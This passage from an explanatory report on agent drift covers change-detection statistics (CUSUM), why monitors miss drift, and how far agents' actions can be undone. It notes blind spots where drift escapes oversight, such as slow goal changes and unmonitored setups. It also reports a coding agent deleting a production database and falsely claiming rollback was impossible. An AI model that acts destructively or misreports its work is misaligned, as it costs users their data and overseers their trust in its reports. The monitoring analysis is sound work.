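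Most actions scored low for risk. One of the riskiest clusters, building code that steals access keys and disguising it as ordinary software features, averaged 6.0. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8, retrieving patients' medical records 4.4, and installing fixes on live web applications 3.6.

Many of these high-risk actions may not have endangered anyone. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were tests of how a model behaves, and it couldn't determine whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place. But the study left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so it could have missed a rare but dangerous use.

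The scores also can't be converted into dollars. Anthropic treats them as comparative, and a score of 6 doesn't mean twice the loss of a 3. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged only 2.2, lower than fixing a live web application, but a single trade could lose a lot of money if the account is large. An operator has to estimate s from what its own agent can access.

The work agents do is changing in ways that could raise s. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on the public API, and mistakes in code are often easy to test for and reverse. But Anthropic's later study found that the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to operating software, such as deploying or configuring it, rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. A wrong command to a running system can affect its users at once. Individual changes may also be getting larger. At the company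 that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

Wider permissions can raise s without changing r. Suppose the company in the running example raises the limit on each payment from $500 to $5,000, and the drifted agent always pays out the maximum. It still takes 1,000 consequential actions an hour and makes 152 harmful payments before it stops, so a monitor that counts actions would show nothing unusual. The expected irreversible loss rises tenfold, from about $600 to $6,100. If repair costs remain at 5% of each payment, the total expected harm also rises tenfold, from about $4,400 to $44,000. If each reversal still takes $25 worth of staff time, the total rises only to about $9,800.

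Some permissions change both how often an agent takes consequential actions (r) and how much each action can do. When an operator lets an agent edit customer records that it could previously only read, steps that used to be harmless become consequential, so r rises even though the agent works no faster.

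## What determines how long drift goes undetected?

The running example assumed a detection delay of 5.6 hours. That figure depends on how much the agent's behaviour changes, how many of its actions the operator inspects, how reliably those inspections detect harm, and how many false alarms the operator will accept. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1950s under the name quickest change detection, and factories use their methods for quality control. The theory covers only the time it takes to gather enough evidence, so delays such as batch processing and human triage add to the total.

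### Fast alarms and false alarms

A monitor receives a stream of observations. In the running example, each observation is one inspected action, marked as harmful or harmless. Even a healthy agent makes mistakes, so suppose that 0.5% of its actions are harmful before the drift and 2.5% afterwards. The increase of 2 percentage points is the harmful share used in the example. Nobody knows in advance when the drift will start. The operator has to choose an alarm rule, which determines after each observation whether to raise the alarm or wait for the next one.

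The simplest rule raises the alarm at the first harmful action an inspection finds. Once the drift has begun, one action in 40 is harmful. If the company inspects a random 100 of the agent's 1,000 actions an hour, the alarm therefore comes after 24 minutes on average. But a healthy agent sets off the same alarm about once every 200 inspected actions, or every two hours. Staff who get twelve false alarms a day will probably stop investigating them. Waiting for more evidence makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real drift.

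Statisticians describe this trade-off with two averages. The first is the number of observations between false alarms while nothing has changed, written γ (gamma). The second is the detection delay, measured in observations from the change to the alarm instead of in hours.

### Page's CUSUM, step by step

The statistician E. S. Page published a rule in 1954 that is still the standard one. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and it keeps a single running score:

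1. Start the score at zero.
2. After each inspected action, work out how likely that result would be after the drift and how likely it would be before. Divide the first probability by the second and add the logarithm of the ratio to the score.
3. If the score is now below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

A harmful action is five times as likely after the drift (2.5% against 0.5%), so it adds ln 5, or 1.61, to the score. A harmless action is slightly less likely (97.5% against 99.5%), so it subtracts 0.0203. About 79 harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one. A healthy agent's harmful actions come about 200 apart, and the score usually falls back to zero between them. When a drifted agent's harmful actions come about 40 apart, the score gains 1.61 from each one and loses 0.79 over the next 39 harmless actions, for a net rise of about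 0.82.

Without the reset to zero, a healthy agent's score would fall by an average of 0.012 per inspected action, reaching about −122 after 10,000 of them. If the agent then drifted, the score would take about 6,000 inspected actions, or 60 hours, just to return to zero.

Setting the threshold at ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations between false alarms. For γ = 100,000, the threshold is about 11.5. At 100 inspected actions an hour, false alarms would be at least 1,000 hours apart on average, or about six weeks.

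### How much evidence an alarm takes

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 how fast such a rule can be. As Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, restates the result, the smallest possible delay approaches the following value as false alarms become very rare, and CUSUM achieves it:

observations needed ≈ ln(γ) / I

I is the Kullback-Leibler information, which is the average amount that one observation adds to the score after the change (before any reset). The formula is easy to understand from the rule itself, since the score has to climb to ln γ and gains I at each step. For the running example:

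I = 0.025 × ln(0.025/0.005) + 0.975 × ln(0.975/0.995) ≈ 0.0204

ln(100,000) / I ≈ 563 inspected actions

The company inspects only a tenth of the actions, so the agent takes about 5,630 actions before the alarm goes off. At 1,000 actions an hour, that takes 5.6 hours.

The detection delay depends on γ only through its logarithm, so making false alarms much rarer adds fairly little time. Making them ten times rarer adds 113 inspected actions, or 1.1 hours, which costs about $650 an episode at the earlier rate of $576 an hour.

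The formula is only a first approximation, and here it is cautious. A direct calculation for the threshold of 11.5 gives a delay of about 555 inspected actions, close to the formula's 563, but it puts false alarms about 14 million inspected actions (16 years) apart, far above the guaranteed 100,000. An operator who wanted one false alarm per 100,000 inspected actions could lower the threshold to about 6.6, which would cut the delay to about 310 inspected actions, or 3.1 hours. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap in the same direction for a rule that detects a rise in failures from 5% to 25%. With about 160,000 observations between false alarms, the exact delay is 41 observations, while the formula gives 53. The running example keeps the cautious threshold of 11.5 and the delay of 5.6 hours.

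### Small and gradual drift

A small change takes much longer to detect than a large one, and the agent does more harm in the meantime. The table shows the formula's results for three sizes of drift, each with a rule tuned to that size.

| Rise in the harmful share | Information per inspected action | Inspected actions before the alarm | Time before the alarm | Extra harmful actions among those inspected | Extra harmful actions in total |
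|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 0.0019 | 5,920 | 59 hours | 30 | 296 |
| 2 percentage points | 0.0204 | 563 | 5.6 hours | 11 | 113 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.2249 | 51 | 31 minutes | 5 | 51 |

When the rise is small compared with the baseline, the information per action is roughly proportional to the square of the rise. Halving the rise therefore makes detection take about four times as long, and the agent does about twice as much harm before the alarm. This assumes that the actions are equally severe in both cases. If large drift also brings more severe actions, it can still do more harm than small drift.

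The operator doesn't know in advance how large the drift will be, so one rule has to serve for all sizes. If the operator tunes the rule for a rise to 2.5% and the harmful share rises only to 1%, the score still falls on average after each action, and only a chance run of harmful actions will trigger the alarm. The delay is then about 18,600 inspected actions, or nearly eight days, compared with two and a half days for a rule tuned to a rise to 1%. Zhou and colleagues prove that an operator who can only give a range for the failure rate after the change should tune to the bottom of that range to limit the worst case.

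Gradual drift begins small, and small drift takes the longest to detect. The following estimate, which does not come from a published source, extends Lorden's formula with a rough approximation. Suppose the harmful share of the agent's actions rises by g per hour from a baseline p₀, and the operator inspects a fraction φ of the agent's r actions per hour. Let v = p₀(1 − p₀).

1. After t hours the rise is gt, and each inspected action carries information of about (gt)² / 2v.
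2. Over T hours, with φr inspected actions an hour, the information adds up to φrg²T³ / 6v.
3. The alarm comes when this total reaches ln γ, so T = [6v ln γ / (φrg²)]^(1/3).
4. By then the agent has taken rgT²/2 extra harmful actions. Substituting T gives ½ × [6v ln γ / φ]^(2/3) × (r/g)^(1/3).

The harm before the alarm therefore grows with the cube root of r/g. It doubles if the drift builds up at one-eighth the speed or if the agent acts eight times as fast. If the share in the running example rose by 0.001 percentage points an hour, the alarm would come after about two weeks and about 530 extra harmful actions. Without the approximation in step 1, which gets worse once the rise exceeds the baseline, the count is about 580. Both counts are also optimistic, because they apply only if the rule is tuned to the exact pace of the drift.

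### What unreliable inspection costs

The calculation so far assumes that the inspection catches every harmful action and never flags a harmless one. Operators often use a second language model, called a judge, for this inspection, and judges make many mistakes. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on labelled agent runs. The model flagged 55% of the failed runs and 5.2% of the healthy ones, whereas Dubey had earlier assumed 90% and 2%.

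Those rates apply to whole runs, but they can illustrate what happens when a judge inspects single actions. In the running example, the share of flagged actions would rise only from 5.4% to 6.4% when the agent drifts. With these errors, the information per inspected action would fall from 0.0204 to 0.0009, and the detection delay would grow from 5.6 hours to more than five days. Most of the added delay comes from false flags. A judge that missed as many harmful actions but never flagged a harmless one would raise the alarm after about 10 hours.

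This makes simple automatic checks more valuable than their catch rates suggest. Dubey wrote one check that recomputes an agent's stated total from the figures it received and another that confirms it made every required call. The total check alone caught 60% of failures and flagged none of 63 healthy runs, and adding the required-call check raised the catch rate to 96%. On the same runs, a statistical monitor of the agent's behaviour caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of the healthy runs. Checks like Dubey's work only on tasks with a computable answer, however, and many agents do work that has none, such as writing emails or negotiating with customers.

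Itkin measured how far real detectors fall short of Lorden's limit. The detectors process a language model's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and are meant to raise an alarm when the model starts to make things up. The test set had 2,700 texts, 943 of them with invented claims. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, Lorden's limit was a delay of about 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector, a small neural network whose output feeds a CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens.

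That average covers only the 24% of cases that the network caught. When Itkin counted each miss as a detection at the end of the text, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens, depending on the detector.

Most of the gap came from the network's score for each token, which carried 0.78 units of information out of an estimated 3.5. Neither extra input data nor a different training objective improved it. Detection took 30.8 tokens with a simple linear score and 17.9 with a better score that still judged each token separately, so improving the score helped more than accumulating evidence over time. For an operator with a limited budget, this suggests improving how well the inspection recognises harm before refining the alarm rule. Invented passages lasted only about 11 tokens on average, which gave the detectors little evidence. Drift, by contrast, lasts until someone fixes it, so a detector gets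 more chances to catch it.

### Detectors that track the wrong signal

An alarm rule with badly chosen weights can take an extremely long time to react, even when every observation is correct. Zhou and colleagues studied agents that store solved problems as memories and reuse the answers, which means they must detect when the facts behind a memory have changed. Many systems do this by counting votes, adding one point for each failure and subtracting one for each success.

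If a count rises by one for each failure, falls by one for each success and can't go below zero, this equal-vote rule is a CUSUM with the wrong scores. Suppose a memory's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%. Three in four uses still succeed, so the count tends to fall, and only an unusual run of failures can trigger the alarm. With the correct weights, a failure counts about seven times as much as a success. The correctly weighted rule took 41 uses to detect the change when false alarms came 160,000 uses apart, and 54 uses when they came 3 million apart. The equal-vote rule took about 230 and 700. Its delay grows as a power of the interval between false alarms, while the correctly weighted rule's delay grows only with the logarithm of that interval.

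Counters without a floor at zero can never detect a fault in some cases, because the credit a memory builds up while it is healthy offsets its later failures. For the same change in failure rate, Zhou and colleagues calculate that one common design has at least a 50% chance of never removing the outdated memory, and another has at least an 89% chance. In one traced case, the correctly weighted rule raised the alarm at the fourth checked answer after the facts changed. Two common counters still hadn't removed the memory when the run ended, and it had produced 2,427 outdated answers by then, compared with 29 under the better rule. An outdated fact is a simpler fault than a changed aim, but an operator who counts an agent's good and bad days equally would have the same problem.

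Drift can also go undetected because a monitor measures the wrong thing. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three models 100-turn conversations in which they had to keep track of something such as a budget or a stock of goods. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Şenol then checked measures that an operator could compute without knowing the right answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as accuracy fell, so a monitor that flags erratic replies would have recorded an improvement. The logical coherence of the replies fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. The model seems to have settled on a wrong understanding of the task and reasoned from it consistently.

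Averaging across topics can also hide drift. In an experiment in *Who Drifted* by Li (2026), a system's answers got slightly worse on a single topic. A monitor that averaged over all topics never raised an alarm, even when a strong judge scored 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic detected the drop with the same share of answers scored. An averaged monitor could similarly miss an agent that starts to mistreat one group of customers but serves everyone else as before.

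A broad measure is less sensitive to any particular change, so measuring everything does not ensure fast detection. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitors that update an estimate of what has changed as new data arrives. On three real datasets, one of them from an AI system that writes clinical notes, these monitors detected shifts faster than fixed monitors with the same false alarm rate. The datasets did not include agents that take actions, so the method's value for detecting drift in such agents is still uncertain.

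### How alarms perform on language models

Li's main experiments address the case where the judge is a language model behind another company's service. Such a judge can change without notice, so a falling score may mean a worse agent or a stricter judge. To distinguish the two, Li uses 200 "anchor" items that people have scored once. The judge scores one of them again after every fifth item in the normal stream. The anchors never change, so if the judge's scores on them shift, the judge has changed.

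To decide when to raise an alarm, the monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets after each anchor that the judge's scores have shifted. If nothing has changed, the bets make no money on average, so a large fortune is evidence of change. The method limits the chance of a false alarm to 10% however long the monitor runs. Li tested it on two datasets, one of general assistant answers and one of summaries. Each test used a stream of 1,200 items with a change after item 300, and Li repeated it 60 times. The table gives the results for the assistant answers.

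| Change in the judge | Largest shift in average score (scale 0 to 1) | Median delay, in items |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | 0.07 | 498 |
| Stricter instructions | 0.15 | 370 |
| Artificial shift | 0.25 | 120 |

Delays shorten as the shift grows, as the theory predicts. They also depend heavily on how much checking the operator does. The monitor detected the new model version in all 60 runs, but with only 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, it detected the same change in 4 runs. On the summaries, the monitor detected the new version in 50 of 60 runs with the full set of anchors.

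Li also ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. One repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, which Li describes as standard industry practice. It raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing changed, because a test with a 5% error rate will eventually give a false positive if repeated often enough. A dashboard that seems to catch drift quickly may therefore just be raising frequent false alarms. The other method, a relative of CUSUM called Page-Hinkley, had few false alarms after careful calibration but detected the new model version in only 8% of runs.

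Calibration is hard to carry over from one agent to another. In a study of 2,823 runs with real tools and several models, Dubey built a monitor that learns from healthy runs what an agent's next step usually looks like and tracks deviations with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen 2.5 and used it on Llama 3.1 for the same tasks, it flagged 75% of the healthy runs and ranked failed runs no better than chance. It worked well after recalibration on Llama 3.1. Operators who switch models therefore have to collect new healthy runs before they can rely on the monitor, and drift is also likely to begin at the switch.

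The monitor's detection rate also depended on the kind of failure. It caught 48% to 100% of runs in which the agent got stuck in a loop, depending on the dataset. It caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes on four of five datasets, but at most 20% of cases where the agent had received the wrong document. Every monitor of this type that Dubey tested missed slow goal changes, because each step looked normal given the one before. Only a measure of consistency across the whole run detected them, and only weakly. This is probably the study's most discouraging result, because slow goal change is close to the definition of drift.

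Drift is also harder to detect in short streams. Şenol set alarm rules using data from GPT-4o-mini, then applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The models received a correct summary of the task at each turn, which kept their accuracy from collapsing, and Şenol made the questions harder partway through. A CUSUM on accuracy detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A rule based on coherence raised the alarm in 11 of 18 with Llama and 16 of 18 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations where nothing changed.

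This failure was partly due to the test's design. The CUSUM averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then ignored its first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. There was also too little data. In Şenol's simulations, a single conversation was enough for 80% detection only if accuracy dropped by about 50 percentage points, but the real drops were between 10 and 30. Pooling six conversations lowered the detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10.

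An operator with many copies of an agent can pool their actions in the same way. This works best when the copies share a memory or a model version and so drift together. If only one copy out of 200 drifts, pooling hides the drift among the actions of the other 199, and the operator has to detect it from that copy's short record of actions.

### Delays that better statistics can't shorten

Some delays don't depend on how informative each observation is. Logs may reach the monitor in batches, a person may have to read the alert, and someone has to decide whether to shut the agent down. In the running example, a nightly batch would add 12 hours on average by the half-interval rule, more than twice the wait for evidence.

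OpenAI's figures for its own coding agents give an idea of what a well-funded company can do. The company said in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. A 30-minute delay would cost $288 in the running example. If a monitor reads a session only after it ends, the delay also includes the rest of the session, which can last hours for a long-running agent. The unmonitored 0.1% was not a random sample. It came mainly from custom or local setups, and an agent that runs only on such a setup could drift indefinitely without triggering an alarm.

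Human involvement also makes delays uneven. Because occasional human approvals produce a few very long recovery times, Or suggests reporting the median so that these don't dominate. The mean is better for estimating harm. Suppose operators handle nine alarms in 5 minutes each, but a tenth alarm waits 10 hours because it came in at night. The median is 5 minutes, but the mean is about 65, and the agent in the tenth case does more harm than the other nine together.

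Diagnosing an alarm also takes time. When the agent's scores fall, Li's method uses a waiting period to check whether the anchors also shift before it attributes the drop to the agent. With a wait of 50 items, it wrongly attributed the drop to the agent in 29 of 120 runs where the judge had become stricter. A wait of 300 items reduced this to 10 runs. At 100 inspected actions an hour, 300 items take three hours, which would cost about $1,700 in the running example unless the operator pauses the agent during the wait.

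Fixed delays limit what more inspection can achieve. If the company in the example inspected all 1,000 actions an hour instead of 100, the wait for evidence would fall from 5.6 hours to 34 minutes. The two-hour stopping delay would remain, so the exposure window would shrink from 7.6 hours to about 2.6. This would save about $2,900 an episode, or roughly $11,900 a year, but require about 7.9 million extra inspections a year. The change would therefore save money overall only if each inspection cost less than about 0.15 cents. In Li's experiments, a call to the stronger judge cost 0.156 cents, so using it would roughly break even. A call to the cheaper judge cost about 0.02 cents, so using it would save money if it recognised harm equally well, but Li designed the system around the risk that it recognises harm less well.

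Another approach is to review each piece of work before it takes effect, so that less harm gets through while evidence of drift accumulates. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of agents in which neighbours score every contribution before anyone uses it, and two of them rewrite it if the score is too low. The system also tracks these scores over many tasks and excludes an agent whose work stays poor. While some agents were degraded, the system answered 83.9% of benchmark questions correctly, compared with 80.7% for the best alternative. This kind of review does little against drift that the reviewers share, which is a real possibility when they all run on the same model.

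## How much of what an agent does can be undone, and for how long?

Once the harmful actions have stopped, the total harm from an episode depends on how much of the damage staff can still reverse. The running example uses fixed values for the irreversible share f (0.8%) and the repair cost k (5% of severity). In practice, both depend on what the agent did, what the operator saved beforehand and how much time has passed.

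### Exact reversal, compensation and no remedy

Some actions can be undone completely. If an agent overwrites a private file and a backup exists, staff can restore the file exactly. Other actions can only be compensated for. A company that charged a customer twice can refund the second payment, but the customer went without the money until then and may have paid an overdraft fee. Disclosure cannot be undone. If an agent emails medical records to the wrong person, the operator can ask the recipient to delete them, but the recipient has already read them.

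*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes similar distinctions. Deleting a newly created file is an exact reversal. Sending a correction after a wrong email, or cancelling a ticket for a fee, is compensation. A settled financial transaction and the deletion of the only copy of some data are irreversible. In the formula, the repair cost k covers both exact reversal and compensation. It is close to zero for a restored file and can be large for a cancelled ticket.

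*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact reversal: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever makes the repair already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An activity log can satisfy only the first condition.

The same action can also be reversible in one place and irreversible in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text and then reopened them. The versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested restored text in an ordinary text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a rich-text editor, so labeling "close tab" as either reversible or irreversible would be wrong for some users.

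Agents can also misjudge whether an action can be undone. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, recounts how Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database and reported that a rollback was impossible. The customer tried one anyway and recovered his data from a saved state. In another case, Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder, didn't detect the failure, and then moved a user's files one by one to the missing folder, which destroyed them. That user apparently had no saved state to return to. Vanlightly's remedies, such as versioned data and read-only backups, must all be in place before the agent acts, so f depends partly on the operator's choices.

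### The 0.8% figure and its limits

The running example takes f from Anthropic's study of tool calls, in which Claude judged that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 1,000 harmful actions include 8 irreversible ones and 992 that staff can reverse at a cost of k each. The irreversible loss exceeds the repair cost only if an irreversible action is more than 992k/8 = 124k times as severe as a reversible one. In general, the break-even ratio is k(1 − f)/f.

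With k at 5%, the ratio is 6.2. If a reversible action in the running example does $500 of harm, an irreversible one has to do more than $3,100 before irreversible losses make up most of the total. One mistaken email to a customer probably costs less than that, and a leaked customer database costs far more.

There are several reasons to think 0.8% is too low for a drifted agent. The most basic is that it is a share of all tool calls, including those that only read something, whereas f is a share of harmful actions, all of which are consequential. If a tenth of calls are consequential, as in the earlier breakdown of the action rate, and these include all the irreversible ones, then 8% of consequential actions are irreversible.

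The average also comes from ordinary agents, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where version control usually keeps earlier states. Anthropic notes that sampling individual calls gives more weight to work with many repeated file edits. A customer-service agent that mainly sends emails could have an f close to 1, since Anthropic gives sending an email as an example of an irreversible action.

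Claude also judged each call in isolation, but steps that are harmless alone can combine to cause irreversible harm. For example, data survives if an agent deletes either the original or the backup, but not if it deletes both. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that takes the sequence into account. Once an agent has read any data in a session, the rule treats every call that could send data out as irreversible unless the operator has approved the destination. In 29 recorded test runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the responsible action, the rule flagged that action every time. A rule that only separated reading from writing flagged it in 18. All 11 extra cases depended on counting a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

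Finally, drift can change which actions an agent chooses. An agent that starts to offer unwanted refunds still takes mostly reversible actions, but if it starts to share customer data more freely, nearly all of its harmful actions are irreversible. The average reversibility of well-behaved agents' actions is a poor guide to either case.

Waghmare and Sufi's own catalogue gives a much higher figure. They labelled 536 agent tools and classed 115 as irreversible, which is 21% of the total and 57% of the tools that change anything. These are shares of the tools available, and agents may rarely use the irreversible ones. The labels are also drafts. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the draft labels had.

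The table shows how the running example changes with f if all harmful actions are equally severe and k stays at 5%.

| Irreversible share f | Break-even severity ratio | Irreversible loss | Repair cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 6.2 | $600 | $3,800 | $4,400 |
| 8% | 0.6 | $6,100 | $3,500 | $9,600 |
| 50% | 0.05 | $38,000 | $1,900 | $39,900 |

If 8% of actions are irreversible, irreversible loss exceeds repair, even when an irreversible action is no worse than any other. The earlier finding that repair makes up most of the total therefore depends heavily on the share being 0.8%.

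### Undo windows

Many actions are reversible only for a while. A deleted file stays in a recycle bin for a set period, and a bank accepts a payment recall until a deadline. If W is the length of this undo window, any action older than W when the agent stops is past undoing. For an agent that acts at a steady rate over the exposure window T, those are the actions from the first T − W hours, so the share of otherwise reversible actions that staff can no longer reverse is:

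max(0, (T − W)/T)

With a 30-day undo window and a 45-day exposure window, 15/45, or a third, of the initially reversible actions can no longer be undone when the agent is stopped. If f, the share of actions that were irreversible from the outset, is 0.8%, the effective irreversible share is about 34%. If staff make all their reversals five days after the stop, that third rises to 20/45, or 44%. The 30-day figure is illustrative, since the real window depends on each service's rules.

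Short reversal windows matter even when staff detect the drift within hours. Suppose staff in the running example can reverse an action only within one hour. The exposure window is 7.6 hours, so 87% of the reversible actions can no longer be undone by the time the agent is stopped, and the expected harm rises from $4,400 to about $67,000. The first hour of exposure adds $576 of expected harm, as before. Each further hour adds the full $10,000, because another hour's worth of actions passes the deadline.

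An operator can create an undo window where none exists by holding outgoing messages in a queue. By the same formula, a one-hour hold would let staff recall the messages from the last hour before the agent was stopped, which is 13% of the total in the running example. Recalling all of them would require a 7.6-hour hold, which is too long for most customer correspondence.

There is little evidence on how long agents' errors remain fixable in real use. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) examined 30 recorded runs in which an agent had made an error, checking at each step whether a fix was still possible. The exact point at which a fix became impossible could be established in nine runs, and in all nine it was the erroneous action itself. In 14 others, a fix was still possible when the run ended. But the runs took place in a simulation with scripted requests, which left out outside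 events that could prevent a later fix, such as a bank settling a payment overnight or a colleague editing the record.

### How later work closes the window early

An undo window can close early if people keep working on what the agent changed. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and then a colleague edited it. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A merge, which compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's whenever the two had changed separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to resolve.

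The same problem occurred with databases, where deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check comparing the two states would not detect the loss. These tests were small, used invented data and were chosen to probe particular weaknesses, so they show that such losses can happen but not how often.

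As a rough estimate of how quickly later work accumulates, suppose other people edit each affected record at random times, on average once every 24 hours. The share of records that nobody else has edited by the time the agent stops is (1 − e^(−T/24)) / (T/24), with T in hours. That is 86% for the 7.6-hour window in the running example, but only about 2% for a 45-day window. The official 30-day deadline would then matter little, because nearly every record would contain later work. Staff would have to separate good changes from bad ones by hand, which raises k, or leave some damage in place, which raises f.

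### Damage that grows until someone repairs it

So far, each harmful action has caused a fixed loss, but some errors keep causing harm until they are corrected. If an agent wrongly suspends a customer's account, the company loses sales every hour until someone reinstates the account. Let c be the loss per hour from one such action, and suppose all repairs take effect at the end of the recovery time R.

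1. The agent takes r × p × (1 − f) × T reversible harmful actions during the exposure window.
2. An action taken t hours after the onset stays in effect for the remaining T − t hours of exposure and for the recovery time R.
3. The actions are spread evenly over the window, so the average action stays in effect for T/2 + R hours.
4. The total loss from the reversible actions is therefore r p (1 − f) c (T²/2 + RT).

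This loss is in addition to the cost of repairs. It grows with the square of the exposure window because a longer window means both more errors and older ones. If c is $1 an hour and recovery takes 24 hours, the loss in the running example is about $4,200, nearly as much as the $4,400 total calculated earlier.

The squared term makes up most of the loss only when the exposure window is more than twice the recovery time. Doubling the exposure window from 7.6 to 15.2 hours multiplies the loss by 2.3 if recovery takes 24 hours, and by 3.3 if it takes two hours. If the harmful share also rises steadily from zero, as in gradual drift, the leading term grows with the cube of the exposure window.

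Stopping the agent sooner reduces this loss more than repairing its actions faster, because it prevents some errors and shortens how long the others last. In the example with a 24-hour recovery, cutting an hour from the exposure window saves about $617, compared with about $151 for an hour cut from the recovery.

The loss from one error has a limit. For example, a wrongly suspended customer eventually leaves for good, and reinstating the account after that recovers nothing. Once the older errors have reached their limits, the total loss again grows only in proportion to the exposure window.

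### Can agents undo their own errors?

A reversible action still does its full harm if nobody reverses it. An operator with thousands of wrong actions to fix might hand the job to an agent, and *SecondChance* tests how well that works. Dokme and colleagues collected 129 errors that agents had made by themselves in simulated customer service, personal apps and similar tasks. They restored the situation just after each error and had 12 models continue from there, with four levels of help. To recover completely, a model had to fix the error, avoid damaging anything else and finish the task. In the customer-service tasks, it also had to tell the user about the error.

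| Help given | Errors corrected, all models | Complete recoveries, all models | Errors corrected, GPT-6.1-sol | Complete recoveries, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice that an error occurred | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Location of the error | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

GPT-6.1-sol, the best model, ran on 75 of the 129 errors. The low rates are partly due to errors that no agent could have fixed. Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 errors, proved that 15 had none, and couldn't determine whether the other 57 could be fixed. But even where a fix existed, the best model completed only 54% of recoveries with a plan, and no model ever corrected 12 of the 57 errors known to be fixable.

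A drift alarm gives about as much information as the second row of the table, or the third if it identifies the action, so passing it back to an agent seems unlikely to achieve much unless someone also works out the repair. Corrections didn't always last either. In one of the three test environments, agents given a plan later undid 13 of the 84 corrections they had made.

Attempts to recover can also add harm. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write and run blocks of code. When a block fails partway through, some of its changes have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the block and runs it again. Among 143 such cases with a clear outcome, 30 recoveries added harm that remained at the end. The rate adjusted for the sampling method is about 25%, with a margin of error from 16% to 34%. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something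 the agent had already done. The others deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

The rate was lower, at 15%, for models from 2025 and 2026, but most of those cases came from a single setup. Trofimov and Novikov caution that some of the new mistakes could have happened without the failure. Still, if a quarter of repairs after drift went wrong and each of those caused a new loss as large as the original, k would rise from 5% to about 30%, and the expected harm in the running example to about $23,000.

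A common safeguard against repeated actions gives each operation an identifier, so that a second attempt returns the stored result instead of acting again. In a pilot with 17 cases, this safeguard did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier when it retried.

Choosing better among repair plans does help. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) built 50 tasks in which an agent on a virtual desktop has already caused harm, such as exposing personal data or running malicious code, and has 15 or 50 steps to repair it. They collected 1,130 human comparisons of pairs of written recovery plans and trained a small model on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then proposed ten plans for each task, and the small model picked one. According to a model fitted to human comparisons, people would prefer the resulting repair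 to one by Claude without this selection step 67% of the time.

That figure measures which recovery people preferred, so it can't be converted into a share of harm undone. People also disagreed about what makes a good recovery. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, agreement was only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). They generally favoured fast, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones. That preference could be wrong after drift, because a quick fix to the visible damage may leave older errors in place.

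In one of the tasks, an agent has posted a file with confidential employee data in a public chat channel. The recovering agent deletes the message, checks who has access and posts the file in the right channel. This isn't an exact reversal under Waghmare and Sufi's third condition if anyone read the file in the meantime. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some harms can't be completely repaired.

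### Rollback systems

Database engineers have long grouped operations into transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. A task's effects stand only if the result meets set conditions, and otherwise the system rolls them back or compensates for them. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and the ability to undo outside effects such as payments in even fewer.

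Rolling back only what is necessary can waste much less work than starting over. Zhai and colleagues had users change their instructions while an agent was partway through a task, such as planning an event. Their method goes back to the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions, compensates for it and continues from there. In 1,008 runs, it discarded an average of 0.78 steps of finished work, compared with 11.41 for starting over, with results of about the same quality. But the tools were simulated and came with labels for how to undo their actions. Each new instruction also contradicted one known action, whereas after drift, staff first have to find out which of thousands of actions were harmful.

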